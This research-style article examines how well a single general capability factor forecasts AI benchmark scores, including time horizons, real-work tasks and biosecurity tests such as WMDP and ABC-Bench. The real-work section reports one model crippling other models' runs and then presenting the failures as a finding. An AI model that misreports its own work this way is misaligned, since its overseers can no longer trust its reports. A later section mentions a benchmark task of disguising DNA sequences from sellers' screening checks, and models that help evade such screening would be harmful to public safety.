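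A harder test is whether the index and the time horizon grow at matching rates. Epoch AI estimates that the best index score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, the time horizon should double about every 4.3 months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, which is also 4.3 months. The data are too imprecise to support such a close match, because the 5 points are a rounded figure and the two growth estimates cover different periods. At 4.5 points per doubling, the predicted doubling time would be 3.9 months.

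The match is poorer around the change of pace in 2024. If a fixed number of index points always equals one doubling of the time horizon, both measures should speed up by the same percentage. According to Epoch AI, growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40% in October 2024. These figures are uncertain enough that the true speed-ups could be equal. If they aren't, a conversion fitted before the change would give the wrong task lengths after it.

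#### Predictions for individual models

Predictions for particular models test the factor more directly. In December 2025, Epoch AI used the index to predict the time horizons of three recent models. According to the news site Aigazine, the predictions were 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92.

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at a little under five hours and GPT-5.2 at about six and a half. Both are nearly twice the prediction, an error equal to about four months of progress. But METR's figures are imprecise. Its 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20, which includes the prediction.

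The index values also changed after the predictions. At 5 points per doubling, the predicted horizons imply that Gemini 3 Pro was then about 2.4 points ahead of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a regularly updated profile of the model, lists GPT-5.2 at 155 points, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 152. GPT-5.2 has therefore gained more than four points on Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 has gained between three and four. A new model starts with few benchmark scores, so its early index value can be several points off. This may matter more than errors in the conversion when forecasting what a model can do in its first weeks.

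Predictions for models released in 2026 are harder to check because METR's tasks are becoming too easy for them. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. The upper end is about 16 times the lower end, which is four doublings, or 20 index points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are the same distance apart, so almost any reasonable prediction would have fallen inside the interval. The growth rates still agreed at the start of 2026, but there is little precise evidence about whether the conversion holds for the newest models.

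### Two models with the same index and different results

All the comparisons so far use tasks that a computer can grade. Real work often has no answer key, so Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. The October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

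In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a model's score on a task is the share of requirements that its work meets. The requirements are those Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes in their work.

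Ordinary benchmarks would miss some of those mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's style. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

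In October, the two leading models had similar index scores and the same average on real work, as a general factor would predict. In November, Hong tested their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were nearly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on real work, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster who knew only the index would have expected about the same score from both.

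This is a good counterexample, but it involves only two models and few tasks. Suppose there were again 11 tasks and each model's scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. Each average would have a standard error of 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about 10.7 points if the scores were independent. A gap of 17 points would then be only 1.6 standard errors. The comparison is probably more precise than this because both models did the same tasks, but chance could still explain part of the gap.

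The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task after Claude Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts most of the time. Removing such tasks makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet automate, but it lowers the average score of a model that has just learned to do them. Scores from different rounds are therefore not quite comparable.

The models ranked in the opposite order on another set of realistic tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although Kan and colleagues considered it poor at software engineering. Neither model is therefore better at real work in general. When two models have the same general capability level, which one scores higher depends on the choice of tasks.

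Epoch AI's indices for separate fields show the same thing for the previous versions. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind on software engineering (164 against 167). Using the general index to predict the software engineering gap would have given an error of five points, or more than four months of progress at the current pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, so its general score combined a strong field with a weaker one.

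An index for one field can correct some of these errors if the field has enough benchmarks. It helps less with the kind of work that Epoch AI graded by hand, because few benchmarks measure judgement or taste. Epoch AI thinks progress on hard-to-check tasks may have sped up less since 2024. If so, the index could keep rising at its usual pace while performance on such work rises more slowly.

### Elicitation and computing time

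The factor describes a model, but an agentic score also depends on the software around the model and on how long the model is allowed to work. The same model can get a different score with better agent software, even though its factor value hasn't changed.

Digital Applied reports that three agents running Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 50.2% and 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. It also cites an analysis by the company Scale that attributes differences of 10 to 20 points to the choice of testing software. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Pimpale and colleagues' study was larger, at 29 points. Their best method using PC-1 had a typical error of 8.2 points, so a forecaster can easily lose more accuracy by assuming the wrong agent than by using a slightly worse capability measure.

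Elicitation can affect forecast dates even more. Pimpale and colleagues expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% in March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation, 22 months later. Safeguards timed to the low-elicitation forecast would have come far too late for an attacker who used the best available agent.

Computing time is an increasingly important part of elicitation. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 came first on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The model averaged 45 minutes per task and produced 275 million tokens over nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for other models. Each task cost $26.54. A company that needs an answer in two minutes can't use the model this way and might get much worse results.

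If each generation of models works longer on the same tasks, part of the apparent gain in ability also comes from more computing time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell, so the cost of a completed task stopped falling. A forecaster who extends the trend implicitly assumes that users will keep paying for longer runs.

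Pimpale and colleagues suggest adding computing time at use to future forecasts. One simple way would be to add a term to the sigmoid:

score = σ(α(C − D) + γ·log₁₀(B))

Here B is the computing budget relative to a standard run, and γ measures how much the task benefits from a larger budget. If γ is 1, a tenfold budget raises a score of 50% to 73%, and a hundredfold budget raises it to 88%. If γ is close to 0, as it might be for a simple question of fact, a larger budget barely changes the score. To estimate γ, researchers would have to run the same models with several budgets, which is expensive for long agentic tasks.

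Some agentic scores would be hard to forecast even with the same agent and budget, because they rise so quickly. In an example from Mantell and Stewart, the best models at first had trouble beating Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months later, they won more than 90% of their runs at the base difficulty. The index rises by about seven points in that time. If the models won 10% of their runs at the start, the logit of their win rate rose by 4.4, or about 0.63 per index point. Near the middle of such a curve, a model three points stronger than expected would win 87% of its runs instead of 50%. Early index values can be off by that much, so a forecaster who is right about the general trend could still be badly wrong about the score.

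Forecast errors can also come from how far apart the scale places models. Zhu built a capability scale from public benchmark scores, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination. The models stayed in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings, but the distances between them changed. Zhu was using the scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality, and removing those benchmarks shifted the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. To forecast agentic scores, the forecaster also has to decide how far ahead of today's models the next one will be. The forecast therefore depends on these distances, and a stable ranking gives little assurance that it will be stable.

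## Why scores rise together and what the factor represents

Forecasts from a capability factor assume that scores on different benchmarks will keep rising together. Whether that assumption is safe depends on why they have risen together so far. One possible reason is that models have a single underlying ability, and anything that strengthens it improves performance on every task. The factor should then give good forecasts even for tasks that no developer has thought about. Another possibility is that larger models trained with more compute get better at everything, in which case the factor will keep rising as long as companies keep buying more compute.

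A third possibility is that developers work on many unrelated skills at once because customers want all of them. The scores would then rise together only while developers keep spreading their effort in much the same way. Part of the pattern could also come from mixing models released years apart in one table, which would make a forecaster too confident about differences between models released in the same month. All of these explanations could be true at once, so it would be useful to know how much each contributes.

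### Correlations inflated by release dates

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank AI models, using only pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as to its rank on another coding test.

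But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its rankings to differ from those of other tests.

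Suppose maths and coding scores are unrelated within each generation of models, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each test. The older generation averages 20% on both tests and the newer one 80%. In a table with equal numbers of old and new models, the gap between generations adds a variance of 30² = 900 to each test, while the differences within generations add only 10² = 100. The two tests then correlate at 900/1000, or 0.9, even though someone choosing between two new models would learn nothing about their coding from their maths scores.

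Krakauer corrected for this by removing the part of each score that the release date predicts. The date accounted for between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The correction lowered the average correlation between the five benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, but all ten pairs still correlated positively.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made the same correction for date on more recent data from Artificial Analysis, which tests every model itself under the same conditions. The table had 12 benchmarks and 96 rows, with some models appearing several times at different reasoning settings. The largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share before the correction and 59.6% after it, a fall of about 15 points. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5, so date may have made no difference.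 When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24 points.

In both studies, most of the common factor remains after the correction for release date. The correction also removes some real progress, because newer models are in fact better. Whether the corrected or uncorrected figure matters depends on the forecast. The shared upward trend is much of what a forecaster wants to predict about the best model two years from now, but it doesn't help distinguish between two models released in the same month. Only the corrected correlations are useful for that.

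### How much of the factor is model size

The best evidence that scale raises many skills together is the close link, described earlier, between compute and PC-1 within model families. A developer changes little except scale between the models of a family, so comparing them is about as close to an experiment as one can get with public scores.

Across families, size explains much less. Kearns studied 4,395 models with published weights on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. The number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. By the earlier formula for PC-1's share, PC-1 therefore explains at least 66% of the variance in the ranks before this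 correction and at least 51% after it.

Model size is one reason scores rise together, but much of the correlation remains after accounting for it. Some of what remains could still be due to compute, because Kearns used only the number of parameters and not the amount of training text.

Kearns argues that the general factor is an illusion, a proxy for model size. The argument is based on fitting several factor models to the same benchmark scores. These factor models differ in whether they relate scores to factors with a straight line or an S-curve, and in whether they also include each AI model's size.

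| Relation to scores | Size included | Largest factors' shares of the shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72%, 16% |
| S-curve | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-curve | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The dominant factor disappears between the first row and the last, but the middle row shows that the S-curve had already split it and that adding size changed almost nothing. The new factors are also about as closely related to size as the old one. Size explains 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, and 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three that replaced it. The factors can also correlate with one another, as Burnell and colleagues' three did, so their correlations may still contain a general factor.

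An S-curve doesn't always split the general factor, either. In Zhu's table, converting the scores to logits raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The tables differ in both models and tasks, and it isn't clear which difference reverses the effect.

Kearns also tested how well each method predicts scores by hiding one task at a time, estimating each model's capabilities from the other 18, fitting a line to the weakest 80% of scores on the hidden task, and predicting the strongest 20%. The mean squared error, on a scale much like logits, was 1.156 for the factors that take size into account, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

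The thesis says its method outperformed principal components, but that claim is too strong because a gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap comes from a single task, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere. Without that task, the errors would be 0.89 and 0.99. The significance test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, even though both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. Comparing the errors task by task is fairer to the new method, but the difference still isn't significant (p ≈ 0.18).

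The comparison with size alone is much clearer, since both methods had lower errors on all 19 tasks. If the general factor were only a stand-in for size, principal components couldn't have outperformed size so consistently. They must also reflect something else that carries over between tasks, such as the quality or amount of training data.

Because part of the factor comes from scale, forecasts for all tasks share a risk that averaging over more benchmarks won't reduce.

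### One underlying ability or many trained skills

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

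AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, scores on a neglected task should rise along with the rest. In a contingent world, developers have to fund each improvement separately, so progress could still be fast and broad, but only while investment lasts and only on the tasks they choose to work on.

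To look for differences beyond general capability, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its index. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from similar cases. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its 12 most influential benchmarks all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so the component again looked like general capability.

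PC-2 was barely larger than would be expected by chance in random data. Its largest positive weights were on agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on two vision benchmarks and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were both in the bottom five, though they are far apart in general capability.

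Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models became very good at it without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability were behind both, they should have improved together. But the evidence is weak, because the component is borderline and a single company's models sit at one end of it.

The one-number scale's errors may partly reflect what each developer optimises for. The scale underestimates Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini models on the image benchmark GeoBench, and it overestimates Gemini 2.0 Flash on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's larger table, four of the five models with the highest PC-2 were Claude models. But PC-2 put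 web research, an agentic task, at the opposite end from coding, so "good at agentic tasks" is probably too broad a description of what sets Claude models apart.

Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing PC-1 from five benchmarks and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten pairs correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer attributes this to specialised abilities that the general factor had hidden, but most of it follows from the arithmetic of removing PC-1. When PC-1 weights all benchmarks about equally, each model's remainders add up to nearly zero, so a model that scores above its general level on one benchmark must score below it on others. With p benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/(p − 1), which is −0.25 for five.

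The positive pairs are more informative because they go against this pull. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59 after the removal, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. But these groups may not last. After the removal, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.92 among models released up to March 2024, but at only 0.13 among those released in the following half-year. Each period has at most eight models, so even a change this large could be noise.

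A more practical check is whether extra factors improve predictions. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. On four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, using three factors lowered the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the error falls from about 9.5 points to 8.7. Three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks. The average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate on the four work benchmarks. So the table probably reflects more than one ability, and a forecaster who uses only one loses a little accuracy on average.

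#### Differences in preparation

Models could also share a deep ability but score differently because their developers prepared them for different tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work that connects the second factor to task preparation, or how much a model has trained on the kind of task a benchmark contains.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tests this idea by giving every model some reinforcement learning on the task before comparing them, without needing a separate set of training examples. GSM8K and MathQA, both sets of mathematics problems, ranked the models quite differently before this training but agreed much more closely afterwards.

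This favours a deep factor, at least within mathematics, because much of the disagreement disappeared once all the models had practised. The evidence would be stronger if the same kind of practice also made mathematics scores agree with those for computer use or vision. Forecasters also have to predict the scores of models as developers release them, and those models won't all have had the same practice.

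Epoch AI also suggests testing whether general capability predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, as it should in a deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the link look weaker than it is. Epoch AI considers developers' spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence for the contingent world than its own PC-2. Even this isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks could help with many others.

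### Factors depend on which models take the tests

The ADeLe Team, which developed a system for rating the demands of AI tasks, objects to extracting abilities from a table of scores at all. A factor can describe only differences between the models in the table. If nearly all of them have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability causes almost no differences in scores and no factor will represent it. Psychologists can accept this limitation because human abilities have a stable structure, but developers replace the population of AI models every few months.

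The ADeLe Team blames changing populations and narrow sets of benchmarks for the field's conflicting results, in which studies have found one, two or three factors. It similarly criticizes the Epoch Capabilities Index because its values depend on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their scale, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any new answers.

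The objection is most serious for forecasting when a task requires an ability that no current model has. Suppose a task requires ten separate skills, and today's models have nine of them to varying degrees but none has the tenth. Every model scores close to zero, and the curve that links the task to the factor is based on nine skills that aren't limiting the scores. When a new model acquires the tenth, its score could jump without any sign of this in the earlier data.

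A table of scores can be jagged, with excellent results on some hard tasks and failures on some easy ones, and still have one factor if all the models are jagged in the same way. If every model does better on graduate-level science than on simple visual puzzles, the puzzles get a higher difficulty on the fitted scale. So the ADeLe Team is less convincing when it also argues that jagged abilities are inconsistent with models having only one to three abilities.

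A four-axis version of the index, published in 2026, widens the tested population to include humans, from average people to committees of experts. Most people score nearly perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank both groups correctly, so this version scores every test-taker on four abilities, labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering.

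The four axes produce quite different forecasts, where a single index would have given one date for all of them. In late August 2026, the leading models were already above every human group in scientific knowledge and had just reached the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence, the trend would take them to the level of a domain expert in spring 2027.

These axes are uncertain. Only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs of the method produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some dates by years. The legacy axis is based mainly on old benchmarks that nobody has run on recent models, so it partly reflects when people stopped using those benchmarks. Still, four axes predicted held-out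 scores better than a single axis did.

The ADeLe Team's solution is to define the abilities in advance. Its system has 18, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. It uses written criteria to rate how much of each ability a question demands, so adding a model to the comparison doesn't change the scales. Researchers can then estimate the level of demand a model can handle and predict whether it will answer a new question correctly.

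These predictions had an average AUROC of 0.80 across 15 models on questions from unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.82 on familiar ones. AUROC is the chance that the method gives a question the model got right a higher predicted probability than one it got wrong, and random guessing would score 0.5. The predictions carry over well to new tasks, but they concern models that already exist. Forecasting a future model would require projecting 18 abilities instead of one, and a fixed list could leave out an ability that turns out to matter.

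### Predicting well without a real ability

A factor can be useful even if it doesn't correspond to anything inside the models, which gives forecasters a good reply to many of these doubts. Krakauer borrows a distinction from research on human intelligence between psychometric g and psychological g. Psychometric g is a statistical regularity, the first component of a set of test scores. It can exist without psychological g, which would be a real capacity that causes the scores to correlate.

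In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson explained how a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose models have 100 small, independent skills, and each benchmark draws on 60 of them at random. Any two benchmarks then share about 36 skills, so their scores correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With ten such benchmarks, PC-1 explains around 64% of the variance. PC-1 still predicts well, because a model with a high PC-1 has many of the 100 skills and will probably have many of the 60 that a new benchmark requires.

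Thomson's picture lies between the deep and contingent worlds, and it seems at least as plausible as either for AI models. In it, improving one skill helps with many tasks but never with all of them. It also fits the forecasting record, which doesn't depend on knowing what the factor is. Ruan and colleagues' preregistered formulas worked on later models, and Pimpale and colleagues got lower errors by going through PC-1 than by predicting scores directly.

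The reply fails when developers change what they train for. Suppose the index depends equally on two groups of benchmarks, and developers have so far improved both by 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale. They then move all their effort to the first group, which now gains 1.10 units a year while the second stops improving. The index still rises by 0.55 a year, so a forecaster who watches only the index doesn't notice the change. Suppose also that each group contains a copy of the invented benchmark from earlier, with a slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.2.

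| Benchmark | Score today | Forecast from the index | Score after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the favoured group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| In the neglected group | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Both forecasts are wrong by 40 points, even though the forecast of the index was exactly right. In a deep world this couldn't happen, because work on the first group would have raised the second too. Forecasters need to know more about developers' plans when training on one skill does less to improve others.

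A milder version of this may already be happening, since the acceleration in 2024 was clearest in mathematics and programming. Curves fitted to older models reflect those models' balance of skills, so their forecasts could now be too low for coding and too high for work that is hard to check.

A forecaster can look for such a change by tracking the residuals, the differences between actual scores and those the factor predicts. If a new generation of models falls below the old curve on one kind of task and above it on another, the balance has probably shifted, and a separate factor for that field would be safer. This works only if people keep testing new models on those tasks.

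## Predicting tests of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry

Among existing models, scores on the best-known test of knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon have followed general capability about as closely as scores on ordinary benchmarks do. There was reason to expect a weaker relationship, because a general factor is likely to predict badly when developers treat one skill differently from the rest. Few customers ask for this knowledge, and some developers try to keep it out of their models.

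### What WMDP measures

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The first version had 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity. Because publishing dangerous facts would help attackers, the questions instead cover what an attacker would have to learn first, topics close to the dangerous ones, or single components of a larger skill. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

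Li and colleagues tested whether this milder knowledge is a good proxy for the dangerous kind. They had withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish, and two open models scored about the same on these as on the public ones. This is what we would expect from a good proxy, though two models are a small sample. A model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help much with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may know many facts without being able to combine them into a workable plan.

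The multiple-choice format also lets models score points without having the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. Amazon used a version with 1,273 biology questions in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), so models could apparently answer about a third of them from the options alone. Many general benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so better test-taking skill would raise scores on both those benchmarks and WMDP, even if hazardous knowledge did not increase.

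### How closely WMDP follows PC-1

Ren and colleagues compared WMDP with the PC-1 they extracted from 12 capability benchmarks. They ranked up to 26 chat models by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They then did the same with training compute in place of PC-1, for the models with a compute estimate.

| Part of WMDP | Rank correlation with PC-1 | Rank correlation with compute |
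|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Chemistry | 81.1% | 83.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.0% | 85.7% |

The paper prints all six numbers with a minus sign. Ren and colleagues were studying safety benchmarks and wanted a higher score to mean a safer model, so they reversed WMDP to give higher scores for less hazardous knowledge. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, so they look less safe on the reversed scale.

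These correlations are about as high as those between PC-1 and the 12 benchmarks used to compute it. When the scores are standardised, PC-1's share of the variance equals its average squared correlation with the benchmarks. That share was 70.8%, so a typical benchmark correlates with PC-1 at about √0.708, or 84%. The correlation is slightly higher than that for WMDP's biology questions and slightly lower for its chemistry questions. The comparison is rough, because the 84% is not a rank correlation and including the 12 benchmarks in PC-1 raises their correlations with it.

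Some of the agreement probably comes from overlapping subjects. The 12 benchmarks include MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, which has questions on virology and computer security. The wide range of models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, probably raises the correlation too.

More importantly, Ren and colleagues measured this correlation only among models that already existed in 2024. They didn't fit a curve to the weaker models and check it on stronger ones, as Ruan and colleagues did for other tasks. A rank correlation also doesn't predict a model's actual score. It suggests that next year's more capable model will probably score higher than this year's, but a forecaster would have to fit an S-curve to estimate whether it will score 70% or 90%.

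### Harder tests

Newer tests measure more than recall. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original VCT study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities.

The UK AI Security Institute uses open-ended tasks and compares models with people with PhDs or equivalent experience. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, these experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%. The institute also has models write laboratory protocols, which it grades on a ten-point scale and has partly checked in a laboratory.

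Models reached these milestones at different times, so a single date for "expert-level biology" would have been wrong for most of these tasks. They passed the experts on general biology questions in early 2024 and on written troubleshooting in mid-2024. They first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024 and did not beat experts at troubleshooting from photographs until mid-2025.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, disguising a sequence from the checks that DNA sellers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot. All the models beat the median human expert on every task they agreed to do. They did worst on the disguising task, which has no published method to follow. The other two tasks are already close to saturation. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment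 design, and two models got perfect scores on the robot task.

None of these teams compared their results with a general factor, and no one seems to have published an estimate of the relation for any of the three sets of tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closest. It compares the company's Beam model with 12 other open-weight models under the same conditions.

| Test | Subject | Beam | Best model | Beam's rank |
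|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Biology | Research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| VCT, text questions only | Virology troubleshooting | 52.0% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1st |
| ABC-Bench fragment design | DNA design as an agent | 82.1% | 100% | 11th |

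A general score could not have predicted both a first and an eleventh place, but the ranks exaggerate the differences. The pathogen test has 100 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, and the top five models were within one point of each other. The fragment task has only ten DNA sequences. The models are also all fairly strong and recent, so the general score could be weakly related to test results among them and still be strongly related across several generations. The pathogen and virology tests avoid the guessing problem, because a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With four statements, guessing would succeed at most about one time in 15.

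#### Refusals

A model may also know the answer and refuse to give it. In ABC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the disguising task, so their scores on it don't measure their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of its attempts at fragment design. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the scores, which is the right choice for measuring ability but leaves few attempts to score.

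How often a model refuses has little to do with its general capability. Reflection AI found that Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests. Ten of the other 12 models, including the stronger Kimi K3, refused less than 36%. A forecaster who fits a curve to raw scores would therefore confuse what models can do with what developers have trained them to withhold. Someone who gets around the refusals would find a more capable model than the curve predicts.

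### Removing the knowledge on purpose

Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from a model without damaging its general capability, which would be impossible if the two were inseparable. They used unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge. Their method, CUT, has two objectives. On hazardous text, it pushes the model's internal activity towards what the same model produces when told that it is a novice. On ordinary text, it keeps the activity close to that of the original model.

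| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after unlearning | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score by 36 points and its MMLU score by 1.5. A straight line through the two original models' scores predicts about 64% in biology for a model with 57% on MMLU, so the residual after unlearning is about −35 points for Zephyr-7B. It is about −42 for Yi-34B. Two models are too few to fit a line reliably, but no plausible line would come close to the unlearned scores. The two unlearned models still differ by 12 points in general knowledge but by less than two in hazardous biology.

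The separation was imperfect, because unlearning also removed much of the introductory virology and computer security that MMLU tests. Li and colleagues didn't attempt unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Older methods did much worse. One left Zephyr-7B with 55% on hazardous biology while cutting its MMLU score to 41.5%. Anyone who has an unlearned model's weights can teach it the removed material again.

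#### Leaving it out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues filtered hazardous knowledge out of the data before training. They made a list of terms from scientific papers related to WMDP's biology questions, and their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained separate models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered data, using the same number of tokens for each.

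The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. To avoid the guessing problem, O'Brien and colleagues also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the other options. The filtered models scored at chance on this version. Their scores on common sense, reading and the non-biology parts of MMLU showed no overall decline. When later trained on 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models resisted relearning it much better than unlearned models did. All of these models were weak by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a leading model.

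The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them. A forecast based on a general factor could therefore be badly wrong for a filtered model on a closed-book test but roughly right for the same model with a search engine.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. It used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. One of the exams was MedQA, which is among the benchmarks used to define PC-1, so a developer can remove even a skill that PC-1 is partly based on.

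The effect of filtering grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. If the pattern holds for much larger models, the general factor's error on a filtered subject will grow as models improve.

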